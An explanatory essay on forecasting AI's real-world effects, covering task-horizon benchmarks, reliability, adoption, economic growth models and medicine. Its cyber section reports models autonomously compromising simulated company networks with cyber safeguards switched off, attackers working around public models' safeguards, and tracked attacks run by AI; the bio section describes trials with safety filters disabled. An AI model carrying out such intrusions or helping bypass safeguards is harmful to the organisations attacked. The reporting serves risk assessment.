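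### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and software can score most of the answers, but real work is messier. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's eight-hour day, partly because the times it records for humans are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when software scored it.

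The November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap by comparing METR-style horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR-style figures are estimated from other benchmark scores, so the exact ratios are doubtful. If the horizon for real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would equal about a year and a half of progress. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon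 has been growing more slowly than that, which would make the delay longer.

Trials with working programmers avoid artificial tasks. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers who chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred the use of AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They expected beforehand that AI would save them about a quarter of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about a fifth. The tools are long out of date, so the result doesn't show whether AI slows developers down now, but their mistaken belief is a good reason to be wary of surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

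In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up with newer tools. The results suggested that AI sped developers up. But many developers avoided tasks they might have had to do without AI, so METR could no longer trust the comparison. AI probably helped most on those tasks, in which case the trial understated its benefit.

A newer pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that newer models help people more on a task with a measurable result, but it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, because every participant used one.

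Tests based on paid work give mixed results. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) contrast two such tests from 2025. In GDPval, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, AI beat human experts more than half the time in some occupations. In the Remote Labor Index, which uses complex projects from freelancers, agents could automate fewer than 3%. The choice of tasks explains part of the difference. The standard of success probably matters too, because an AI's work can be judged better than an expert's half the time and still fail too often for a client to accept it without checking it.

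Both results describe models from 2025. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a recent test of six models on tasks from the daily work of the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its own index of AI capabilities. Epoch is a single employer with unusual work, but its test is closer to what the forecasts predict than an exam is.

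Somerstep and colleagues tested the open model Kimi K2.5 on almost 5,000 simulated office scenarios. It scored 4.08 out of 5 on average for following the right overall procedure but made only about 60% of the required tool calls correctly. An office could use such work if someone corrected the details, but sending it straight to a customer would be risky.

### When imperfect systems are good enough

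People who expect capability to decide the outcome can reply that reliability is improving too. On the 16-out-of-16 measure in Humanity's First Exam, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. If the doubling times stay this close at higher success rates, as METR expects, requiring higher reliability delays a consequence by a fixed number of doublings.

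A forecaster can convert the gap between the 50% and 99% horizons into a rough delay. Under Ord's constant failure rate, the 99% horizon must double 6.1 times to reach the present 50% horizon, which takes about 22 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Under Hamilton's falling rate, it must double 10.2 times, which takes about three years. Both figures depend on the trend continuing and the work resembling METR's tasks, so for messier jobs they are better treated as lower limits.

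Checking can make up for much of an agent's unreliability in the meantime. An agent that gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time finishes about 61% of jobs. If a check catches nine in ten errors and the agent retries those steps once, with the same 99% success rate, the error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.11% and the agent finishes about 95% of jobs.

When results are easy to check, the erratic agent from the start of this section may be better than the consistent one. Given three tries at each task and a perfect check, it succeeds 97% of the time, because 1 − 0.3³ ≈ 0.97. The consistent agent stays at 70%, since it fails the same 30 tasks however often it tries. Narayanan's low opinion of the erratic agent is therefore right only when checking is difficult or a failed attempt does damage. Programming and mathematics suit retries because software can run tests on code and verify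 formal proofs.

When a person has to check an AI's work, the review time may determine whether using the AI is worthwhile. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, an agent gets it right 70% of the time, and the person redoes the failures. If review takes 15 minutes, the average total time is 15 + 0.3 × 60 = 33 minutes. If review takes 45 minutes, the average rises to 63 minutes, and the person would have been faster without the agent. Experienced developers on familiar code are especially likely to lose time this way, because they work quickly by hand and have high standards for what they accept.

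Rabanser and colleagues accept much of this reply. They point out that coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because a programmer reviews the output before it takes effect. They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. Narayanan thinks that for now an agent can do only two of three things, which are to be general-purpose, to work on high-stakes tasks, and to run without human supervision.

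How reliable an AI system must be for a forecast to come true depends on what the forecast predicts. If the forecast is that programmers will produce more code, an agent that is right 70% of the time may be enough, provided review is quick. If the forecast is that a company will let agents change its production database unsupervised, even 99% may be far too low, because a single failure can destroy the data. Self-driving cars are an extreme case, since their failures are rare but can kill people.

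## Asking how many people must use the system before the consequence follows

Even a reliable system has no effect until someone uses it, and predicted effects differ greatly in how many users they require. AI can noticeably raise a country's productivity only if it does a good share of the country's work. But one criminal group using the same system may be enough to shut down a hospital's computers.

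A **many-adopter consequence**, such as productivity growth, mass job loss or better health care, follows only once a large share of some population uses the technology. A **few-adopter consequence** can follow when a handful of people or organisations use it. Examples include misuse, some military uses, and AI research inside AI developers.

The two call for different arithmetic. The effect on productivity is roughly the share of work that uses AI, multiplied by the gain on that work. If AI makes people 20% more productive and they use it for 5% of all work, total output rises by about 1%, and every firm that holds out lowers the figure. For an event that needs only one success, the probability is

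1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where n is the number of independent attempts and p is the chance that any one of them succeeds. With 1,000 attempts and a chance of one in a thousand each, the probability is about 63%. If nine in ten of those attackers never take up AI and so drop out, it falls to about 10%. But if better AI then raises the chance per attempt to 5%, the remaining 100 attempts give a probability of more than 99%. A survey showing that 90% of people do not use AI would be strong evidence against a productivity boom and weak evidence against a successful attack.

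### The key-adopters argument

Narayanan and Kapoor based their forecast of slow diffusion partly on about 50 uses of prediction software, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Institutions still mostly use decades-old statistical methods for these predictions, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider safety a major reason. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

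AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a mid-2025 reply by the group behind *AI 2027*, objects that these are the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital buys a sepsis tool after months of meetings, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. That is good evidence that individuals can get around a slow institution, but weaker evidence that patients will soon have better health care, since much of that depends on what the hospital does.

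The argument is more persuasive when applied to particular actors. Most of the group's case for AI's importance concerns AI laboratories, government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military. Laboratories come first because AI that speeds up AI research would produce better AI, which could speed up the research again. Laboratories are also lightly regulated, skilled at using AI, and able to use their own latest models immediately. For government, AI Futures cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. For the military, it cites contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025, more than a year earlier than AI Futures' scenario had assumed.

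Its most striking example is the tariffs the US announced in April 2025. The rates resembled what four popular AI models recommended when people asked them how to calculate tariffs. The government denies having used AI. If it did, one staff member affected world trade in a single session, and statistics on hours of AI use would not have shown it.

These actors face frictions too. A ministry has to follow procurement rules and protect secret data, and an army has to train people and test equipment before relying on it. Much work remains between signing a contract and using a system in operations, and AI Futures itself infers only that the military is planning to use AI for something. The survey of government employees measures how often they use AI, but that use could be drafting routine letters. Even a laboratory that adopts a new model immediately may have to wait for chips or for experiments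 to finish.

AI Futures concedes that industry faces more barriers, particularly where it needs robots and refitted factories. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 forum post on the same side of the debate, goes further and grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But it argues that slow adoption by institutions is evidence about institutions, not the technology. So the two sides are closer than their titles suggest on consequences that require many adopters, and much of their dispute is about what a few organisations could do.

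### AI research inside laboratories

Laboratories almost certainly use their own tools heavily. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code has written about 90% of its own code. But the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. AI may be writing code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, and researchers also have to choose experiments, run them and interpret the results.

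The 1.8-fold speed-up from a newer model in METR's pilot comes closer to supporting the argument, because making a model-training script run faster is part of AI research. Naam's finding of much shorter horizons on work inside OpenAI and Google is less favourable. The two findings are compatible if AI greatly speeds up well-defined research tasks and helps much less with the rest, but neither is an estimate of the speed-up for a whole laboratory.

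Laboratories are in the best position to produce that figure. Sarma and colleagues consider how much AI is speeding up AI research to be the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. They recommend that laboratories develop standard ways to track it, and warn that competition may discourage any one company from sharing its results. Without those results, outsiders would have to infer the speed-up from indirect signals, which is much less reliable. National surveys of AI use can't replace them, because the share of firms using AI would stay the same even if five companies tripled the speed of their research.

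### Biological misuse

Biological misuse would also need very few users, but most of the evidence comes from tests of knowledge. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI systems match or exceed experts on many benchmarks of relevant knowledge. One model outperformed 94% of specialists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

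Those results do not show how likely anyone is to succeed. The need for materials, equipment and practical skill remains a serious barrier. Laws and treaties restrict direct study of the question, so researchers often use harmless substitutes. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on practical help as mixed, with one developer's study finding substantial assistance and earlier studies finding little or none. They also report disagreement about whether AI mainly helps novices or people with expertise.

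*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, by the research group Active Site. Active Site gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that stood in for more dangerous work. About half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety filters off.

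Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that combined all the tasks. They estimated that AI increased success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls this a positive trend but acknowledges that it was not statistically significant.

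Specialists and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of people with AI to succeed and 12% of those without. They were badly wrong about how many people would finish, but the trial can't show that they were wrong about the effect of AI. Their forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the ranges for both the combined estimate and the main result (0.24 to 2.62). Only nine people finished, so the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

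The trial's averages also describe ordinary novices, whereas misuse could depend on one unusually able and persistent person. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so finishing it would not have shown that a participant could do everything alone. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, and the models are now more than a year old.

Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* extends the argument from laboratory skill to outbreaks. Respondents predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. They took seriously the possibility that a few users could cause an outbreak, but they did not expect the risk to rise in proportion to the capability. They may have expected the remaining barriers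 to offset much of the gain, or thought that many such outbreaks would be accidents.

### Cyberattacks in tests and in the record

Cyberattacks allow a better comparison between tests and reality because they are common and investigators publish reports on many of them. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the latest test. The institute, a UK government body, builds simulated company networks and measures whether AI can break into them without human help. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute's hardest network so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

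Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also lists reasons for caution: the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

AI cyber capability has progressed faster than the AI Security Institute estimated. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that two later models did significantly better than even that trend. The exact rate is uncertain because the institute had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours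 or more.

*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) introduced *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker of attacks outside the laboratory. The tracker includes published cases in which attackers used AI or in which credible evidence suggests that they did.

| Year | Reported attacks involving AI | Attacks in which AI did some of the attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
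| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The monthly rate in 2026 is about 2.5 times the 2025 rate. Cases in which AI did some of the attack work, with or without a person directing it, rose about sevenfold. Some of this growth may come from investigators looking harder for AI, and most of the tracker's entries rely on a single independent publisher. The tracker also misses many cases. *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) describes a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic alone banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. Not every banned account carried out an attack, but the number suggests that published cases are a small part of the total.

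The link to AI in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* could mean anything from a better-written email to an automated break-in, and the percentage alone does not show how many attacks would have failed without AI. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that AI had mostly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger, and they knew of no report of AI carrying out a real attack from start to finish. In August, THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) described much the same pattern. By November, however, the tracker had classed 25 attacks as run by AI on its own.

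Recorded attacks have therefore increased quickly, but nothing in the record resembles the 12 out of 12 in the test. One likely reason is that attackers using public models must get past safeguards. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, avoid that obstacle but are less capable. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found them 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on cyber tasks, and the gap has since narrowed. If the older lag applied to Zero Energy, open-weight models would solve it between June and October 2027. The institute cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability. Unlike the test networks, real networks may also have defenders who notice an intruder.

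A state with its own AI developers does not need to wait for open models. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* covers a lecture by Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Horne said the centre had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed states were behind around three-quarters of them. Those figures show how much harm a small number of actors can cause, though not how many of the attackers used AI.

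### Why protection needs more adopters than attack

After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC said that organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The advice is sensible, but thousands of separate organisations would each have to follow it. AI can help them find weaknesses before attackers do, but a repair protects only those who install it. Bengio and colleagues add that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools because there is no standard method for checking the tools' quality. Attackers don't need one, because a tool that fails nine times in ten may still be useful to them.

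Replacing encryption involves the same asymmetry on a much larger scale. Much of the internet's encryption depends on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve. One attacker with such a machine could read a great many messages. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses problems that researchers expect to be hard for quantum computers too. Adopting it requires new software, and sometimes new hardware, in servers, phones, payment systems and industrial equipment, and both ends of a connection have to support the new method.

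Official timetables allow many years for the move to post-quantum cryptography. In *Timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography*, published in March 2025, the NCSC asked organisations to identify what they need to upgrade and make a plan by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031, and finish by 2035. NIST's draft timetable of November 2024 would discourage common uses of the older methods after 2030 and disallow the methods after 2035. An organisation that is on schedule in 2026 may therefore still be listing its systems.

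The threat also begins before anyone can break the encryption, because an attacker can copy encrypted data now and read it later. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed this as a simple inequality. If data must stay secret for x years, migration takes y years, and an attacker will be able to break the old encryption in z years, some of the data is at risk whenever

x + y > z

Suppose that a hospital finishes its migration in 2035, nine years from now, and that its records must stay secret for ten years. A record sent under the old encryption just before the migration ends must stay secret until 2045. If an attacker gains the ability to break that encryption in 2040, z is 14 and x + y is 19. The records sent in the last five years of the migration will then be vulnerable, even though the hospital finished migrating five years before the attacker gained the ability.

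### When evidence about diffusion is relevant

A forecaster can decide whether diffusion evidence matters by asking whether the consequence could still follow if 99% of people and organisations never used the system. If it could not, adoption surveys and the history of earlier technologies are directly relevant to the forecast. Otherwise, they help little in predicting its timing, and the forecaster should find out whether the few actors who matter have access to the capability and want to use it, and what else they would need.

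Many forecasts must be split into stages before we can ask this question, because the number of users they require changes from one stage to the next. In AI Futures' account, a few laboratories first use AI to speed up their research, and the resulting systems then transform the economy. Slow adoption by ordinary firms is no reason to doubt the first stage. But the second stage could still be slow even if the first is fast, unless the new systems can also remove the obstacles to their own spread.

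For harmful consequences, the forecaster should also ask how many organisations must adopt a protection before it works. If safety depends on most organisations upgrading, slow diffusion makes the harm more likely. Evidence that hospitals are slow to change their software is a reason to expect both fewer job losses among radiologists in the next few years and more successful attacks on hospitals.

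## Working out how far the remaining human steps limit the result

Most jobs include steps that AI doesn't speed up, at least at first, and these steps limit the total gain. A forecaster can calculate the limit using only the share of the work that stays at its old speed.

### The basic formula

Suppose AI makes some steps of a job k times as fast, and those steps used to take a share s of the time. The other steps still take 1 − s of the original time, and the faster ones now take s/k. The speed of the whole job therefore rises by a factor of

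1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little to speed up a program if part of it has to run in sequence. As k grows, s/k shrinks towards zero and the whole factor approaches 1/(1 − s).

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Total speed-up if those steps become 10 times as fast | Total speed-up if they become instant |
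|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.43 | 1.5 |
| Two-thirds | 2.5 | 3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| All of it | 10 | No limit |

If AI already makes a third of the work ten times as fast, making that third instant would speed up the whole job by only another 5%. Extending the tenfold speed-up to a second third of the work would instead speed up the whole job by 75%. So a forecaster should usually pay more attention to whether AI can do a new step than to how much faster it has become at an old one.

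### Deciding, executing and delivering software

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan divides software engineering into three layers. The first is deciding what to build, which includes finding out what customers need and writing a specification. The second is execution, which means writing and debugging code. The third is delivery, which covers testing the software, fitting it into customers' systems, maintaining it, and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it. Narayanan thinks AI is compressing only the middle layer, which was "maybe one-third" of the work to begin with.

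If coding is one-third of the work, coding ten times as fast makes the whole job 1.43 times as fast, and instant coding makes it 1.5 times as fast. The one-third is a rough guess, but the limit stays low even if coding is half the work. The two figures would then be 1.8 and 2.

The gain could be even smaller if deciding and delivering are taking longer as coding gets faster, as Narayanan suspects. For example, someone has to understand all the extra code. If coding became ten times as fast, deciding and delivering would together have to take 45% longer to cancel the whole gain.

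It could also be much larger, because AI may speed up work outside the middle layer. Engineers test and integrate software largely by writing and running more code, so AI agents may well speed that up. If AI doubled the speed of deciding and delivering and made coding ten times as fast, the whole process would be about 2.7 times as fast. Accountability is harder to hand over, since a customer who loses data will want a person or a company to hold responsible. Faster coding can also save time on deciding. A team might build five rough versions and show them to the customer instead of writing a long specification. The formula leaves out these savings because it treats the steps as fixed.

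People often go straight from a speed-up to a forecast about jobs. Narayanan rejects the inference that if AI makes engineers ten times as productive, companies will need a tenth as many. One problem is that coding ten times as fast is only a 1.43-fold speed-up overall. Another is demand. A fixed amount of software would need 30% fewer hours, but cheaper software may lead people to want more of it. If prices fall in line with hours, employment changes by a factor of

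(total speed-up)^(ε − 1)

where ε is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. With a speed-up of 1.43, employment rises by about 20% if ε is 1.5 and falls by about 16% if ε is 0.5.

There is some evidence that demand for software is elastic. Narayanan says that since the days of machine code, new tools have raised programmers' productivity nearly tenfold on several occasions, and employment in software has grown by a factor of roughly 10,000. But the profession started out tiny, and none of the earlier tools could take over deciding or delivering. If AI made all three layers ten times as fast and ε were 0.5, employment would fall by more than two-thirds.

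### Acemoglu's estimate for the whole economy

The same kind of reasoning can give an estimate for a whole country. The best-known example is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 calculation, published as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). It relies on a result called Hulten's theorem, which implies that the gain in productivity is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on them. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an article for Epoch AI, goes through the steps:

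1. Tasks that language models could affect make up about 20% of US work, measured by wages.
2. Automation would be worth the cost for about 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks.
3. It would save about 30% of the labour cost of each task. Labour is about half of the total cost, so the total saving is about 15%.
4. The gain is 0.046 × 0.15, or about 0.7% over ten years.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision rather than language models. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his estimate.

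Erdil's main objection is that Acemoglu assumes AI will keep roughly the abilities it had when he made the estimate. Erdil considers 0.7% reasonable for a technology that amounts to better and cheaper language models, but expects the AI of the 2030s to do many tasks that the models of 2024 could not. Lists of AI's abilities go out of date quickly. The table that the computer scientist Andrew Ng published in 2016 did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions, all of which were prominent uses by 2025.

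This is a strong objection to the inputs, but anyone can redo the arithmetic with different ones. If AI could affect half of all tasks, automation were worthwhile for 80% of those, and it cut their total cost by 30%, the gain would be 12% over the decade, or a little over 1% a year. That would be a large change for a rich country, but far short of explosive growth.

Acemoglu also leaves out most of what AI might do for research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a forum post, calls this omission the paper's biggest problem and suggests that even a modest change in how scientists work could double productivity growth. Faster research would make the gains compound, and a model of one-off savings on a fixed list of tasks cannot capture that effect.

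### The weak-links model

Acemoglu's estimate is low because AI affects few tasks and saves little on each. Jones and Tonetti also find that the gain is limited, even though they allow AI to become infinitely good at a large part of the economy.

The reason is that many tasks are weak links, meaning that the economy needs all of them and can't easily make up for too little of one with more of another. Economists measure how easily it can do so with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, tasks go together in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At σ = 1 or more, an endless supply of one task can make up for a shortage of the rest. If AI takes over tasks that account for a share s of the economy and becomes infinitely productive at them, output rises by a factor of

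(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of US output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% at Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3. Automating half of all paid work, which accounts for about a third of output, would raise total output by just under a fifth if σ is 0.3, but would more than triple it if σ is 0.75. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody can observe directly.

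Jones and Tonetti have two main reasons for choosing a low σ. First, estimates of how easily machines can replace labour mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model the true σ must be lower than that. Second, the share of business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily make up for other inputs, that share should have risen. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones as saying that a present-day desktop has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet US growth has stayed near 2% a year.

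The gain of just under a fifth is probably too low even if σ is 0.3, because the calculation leaves out what the displaced workers do next. If they all moved into the remaining human tasks and were as productive there as the people already doing them, the labour in those tasks would double, and the same model would give a gain of about 48%. Retraining half the workforce would take a long time, so the 48% is better treated as a ceiling.

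Jones and Tonetti forecast growth by assuming that AI takes over more tasks each year, including research tasks. They first estimate that, since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit came from moving work from people to machines. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the US would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth, however good the machines became.

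If AI continues this pattern, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. In a second case, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model is no longer useful by that point. The second case also starts from growth of 4.2%, about twice what the US has had.

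In the slow case, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines can eventually do every task or only 97% of them. People who disagree about whether AI will ever replace a kindergarten teacher can therefore agree about growth in the 2050s, if they agree about how quickly automation proceeds.

That speed is the weakest part of the evidence. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list tasks in each industry and estimate what share of each was automated in different years. When they halved the resulting rate of automation, the 3.6 points fell to 0.1. They also mark the paper as preliminary, and the figures still seem to be changing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger's response to a talk by Charles Jones, gives the fast case's growth by 2040 as 13% rather than nearly 10%. The blogger expects at least 30%, mainly because they think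 automation will come sooner.

### The case for explosive growth

Economists in this debate usually define explosive growth as 30% or more a year, roughly ten times the present rate. The basic case for it is that labour is the one major input an economy can't build more of. A country can invest in more machines, but each extra machine adds less output if the number of workers stays the same. If AI could do everything workers do, a country could build AI workers too, use them to produce more, and invest the proceeds in still more AI workers.

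Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, show that AI workers could produce explosive growth even without new inventions. They estimate that building an AI worker would cost about $15,000, based on the price of chips and an estimate of the computation a human brain performs. In their model, an economy with such workers would grow by more than 30% a year if it invested at least 20% of its output, an ordinary investment rate. The $15,000 covers only computing and electricity, so a worker that also needed a robot body would cost more. They warn against high confidence in explosive growth, because regulation or shortages of land and energy could prevent it.

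Faster research strengthens the case. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research that help one another. Better software speeds up research on chips, for example, and a richer economy can pay for more research on both. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are stronger than the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to unlimited growth within six years.

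This answers part of a complaint in Coey (2026), *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas improves every task, so researchers can't concentrate on the bottlenecks, although a company would have a strong incentive to do so. AI research also can't speed itself up separately from the rest of science. Coey admits that it is much easier to suggest changing these assumptions than to build a model that does so.

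Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks quickly enough, and the main disagreement is over whether it will. In Jones and Tonetti's slow case, machines initially take over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, half would be automated in about 40 years. In the fast case, the rate is 4%, and it would take about 17 years. A six-year explosion requires AI to take over tasks much faster than either rate. It also requires that adding AI researchers speed up research, and Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that this is hard when each experiment depends on the last.

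*Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, economist Benjamin Jones's 2021 review of a report by Tom Davidson, contains some of the clearest objections to explosive growth. Growth of 30% a year would make people about 700 times richer in 25 years. Jones notes that as people get very good at producing something, its price falls and it shrinks as a share of the economy. One combine harvester in Illinois gathered 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, but farming has fallen from about half of US output to a couple of percent. Even full automation may not help if something else is the limit. For example, self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster.

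Davidson replied that huge growth might need fewer new inventions than this suggests. Average world output was about $10,000 per person, and some people already consumed $1 million a year. If AI let everyone live like that within 18 years, the economy would have grown by about 30% a year. Davidson thinks this would need little new infrastructure. That is hard to believe, because rich people spend a lot on large houses, travel and other people's time. He suggests more convincingly that AI could give everyone expert medical and legal advice, and guide a plumber or factory worker through unfamiliar jobs, without any rebuilding.

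The harvester is good evidence about technologies that do one thing, but AI that could do every task would leave no human steps to hold back the rest of the economy. History therefore gives little reason to reject the claim that such AI would cause explosive growth, but a much better reason to doubt that AI that can do most tasks would come close to causing it. Trammell and Korinek make a similar distinction in their review of the economic literature. In the models they review, growth reliably rises dramatically if machines can do all the work of production, including making more machines, but automating research alone may not be enough.

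Bottlenecks do not slow harm in the same way as they slow growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones argues that weak links may make the risks arrive sooner, because damaging one essential link can stop everything that depends on it. AI that is superhuman only at software could add little to growth and still let someone bring down the financial system.

### Amodei's forecast for medicine

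*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, considers bottlenecks that forecasts of great benefits from AI often leave out. Amodei assumes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for weeks at a time, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He predicts that it would deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years.

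Amodei suggests asking how much extra intelligence helps with a task once there is already plenty of it. An air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for cells to grow gains little from more ideas. He lists five things that could become the limit:

| Limiting factor | Example from the essay |
|---|---|
| The speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed pace |
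| Missing data | Physicists lack the measurements to choose between theories |
| Complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead |
| Human constraints | The law requires clinical trials, and people are slow to change their habits |
| Physical laws | Every computation needs a minimum of energy |

Amodei bases his argument for a tenfold speed-up on the claim that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because they seem to depend on talent more than on money or waiting. The same researchers often make several of them. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He is very sceptical of a century of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to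 work the first time.

By the formula, even the tenfold forecast requires at least 90% of the time that progress now takes to be spent on steps AI can speed up. If slow experiments and trials that must run one after another take up 20% of the time, progress can become at most five times as fast.

Amodei can avoid part of this problem because many projects can run at the same time. Long trials delay the first cures, but they don't have to reduce the number that arrive each year after that, as long as there are enough patients and doctors for all the trials. The delay still matters because the forecast has a deadline. If AI designed a thousand excellent drugs in its first year and each needed ten years of trials, none would reach patients within the decade.

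Amodei's forecast therefore depends on much shorter trials. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. The number needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter of the patients. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks about a year is realistic for treatments that work very well.

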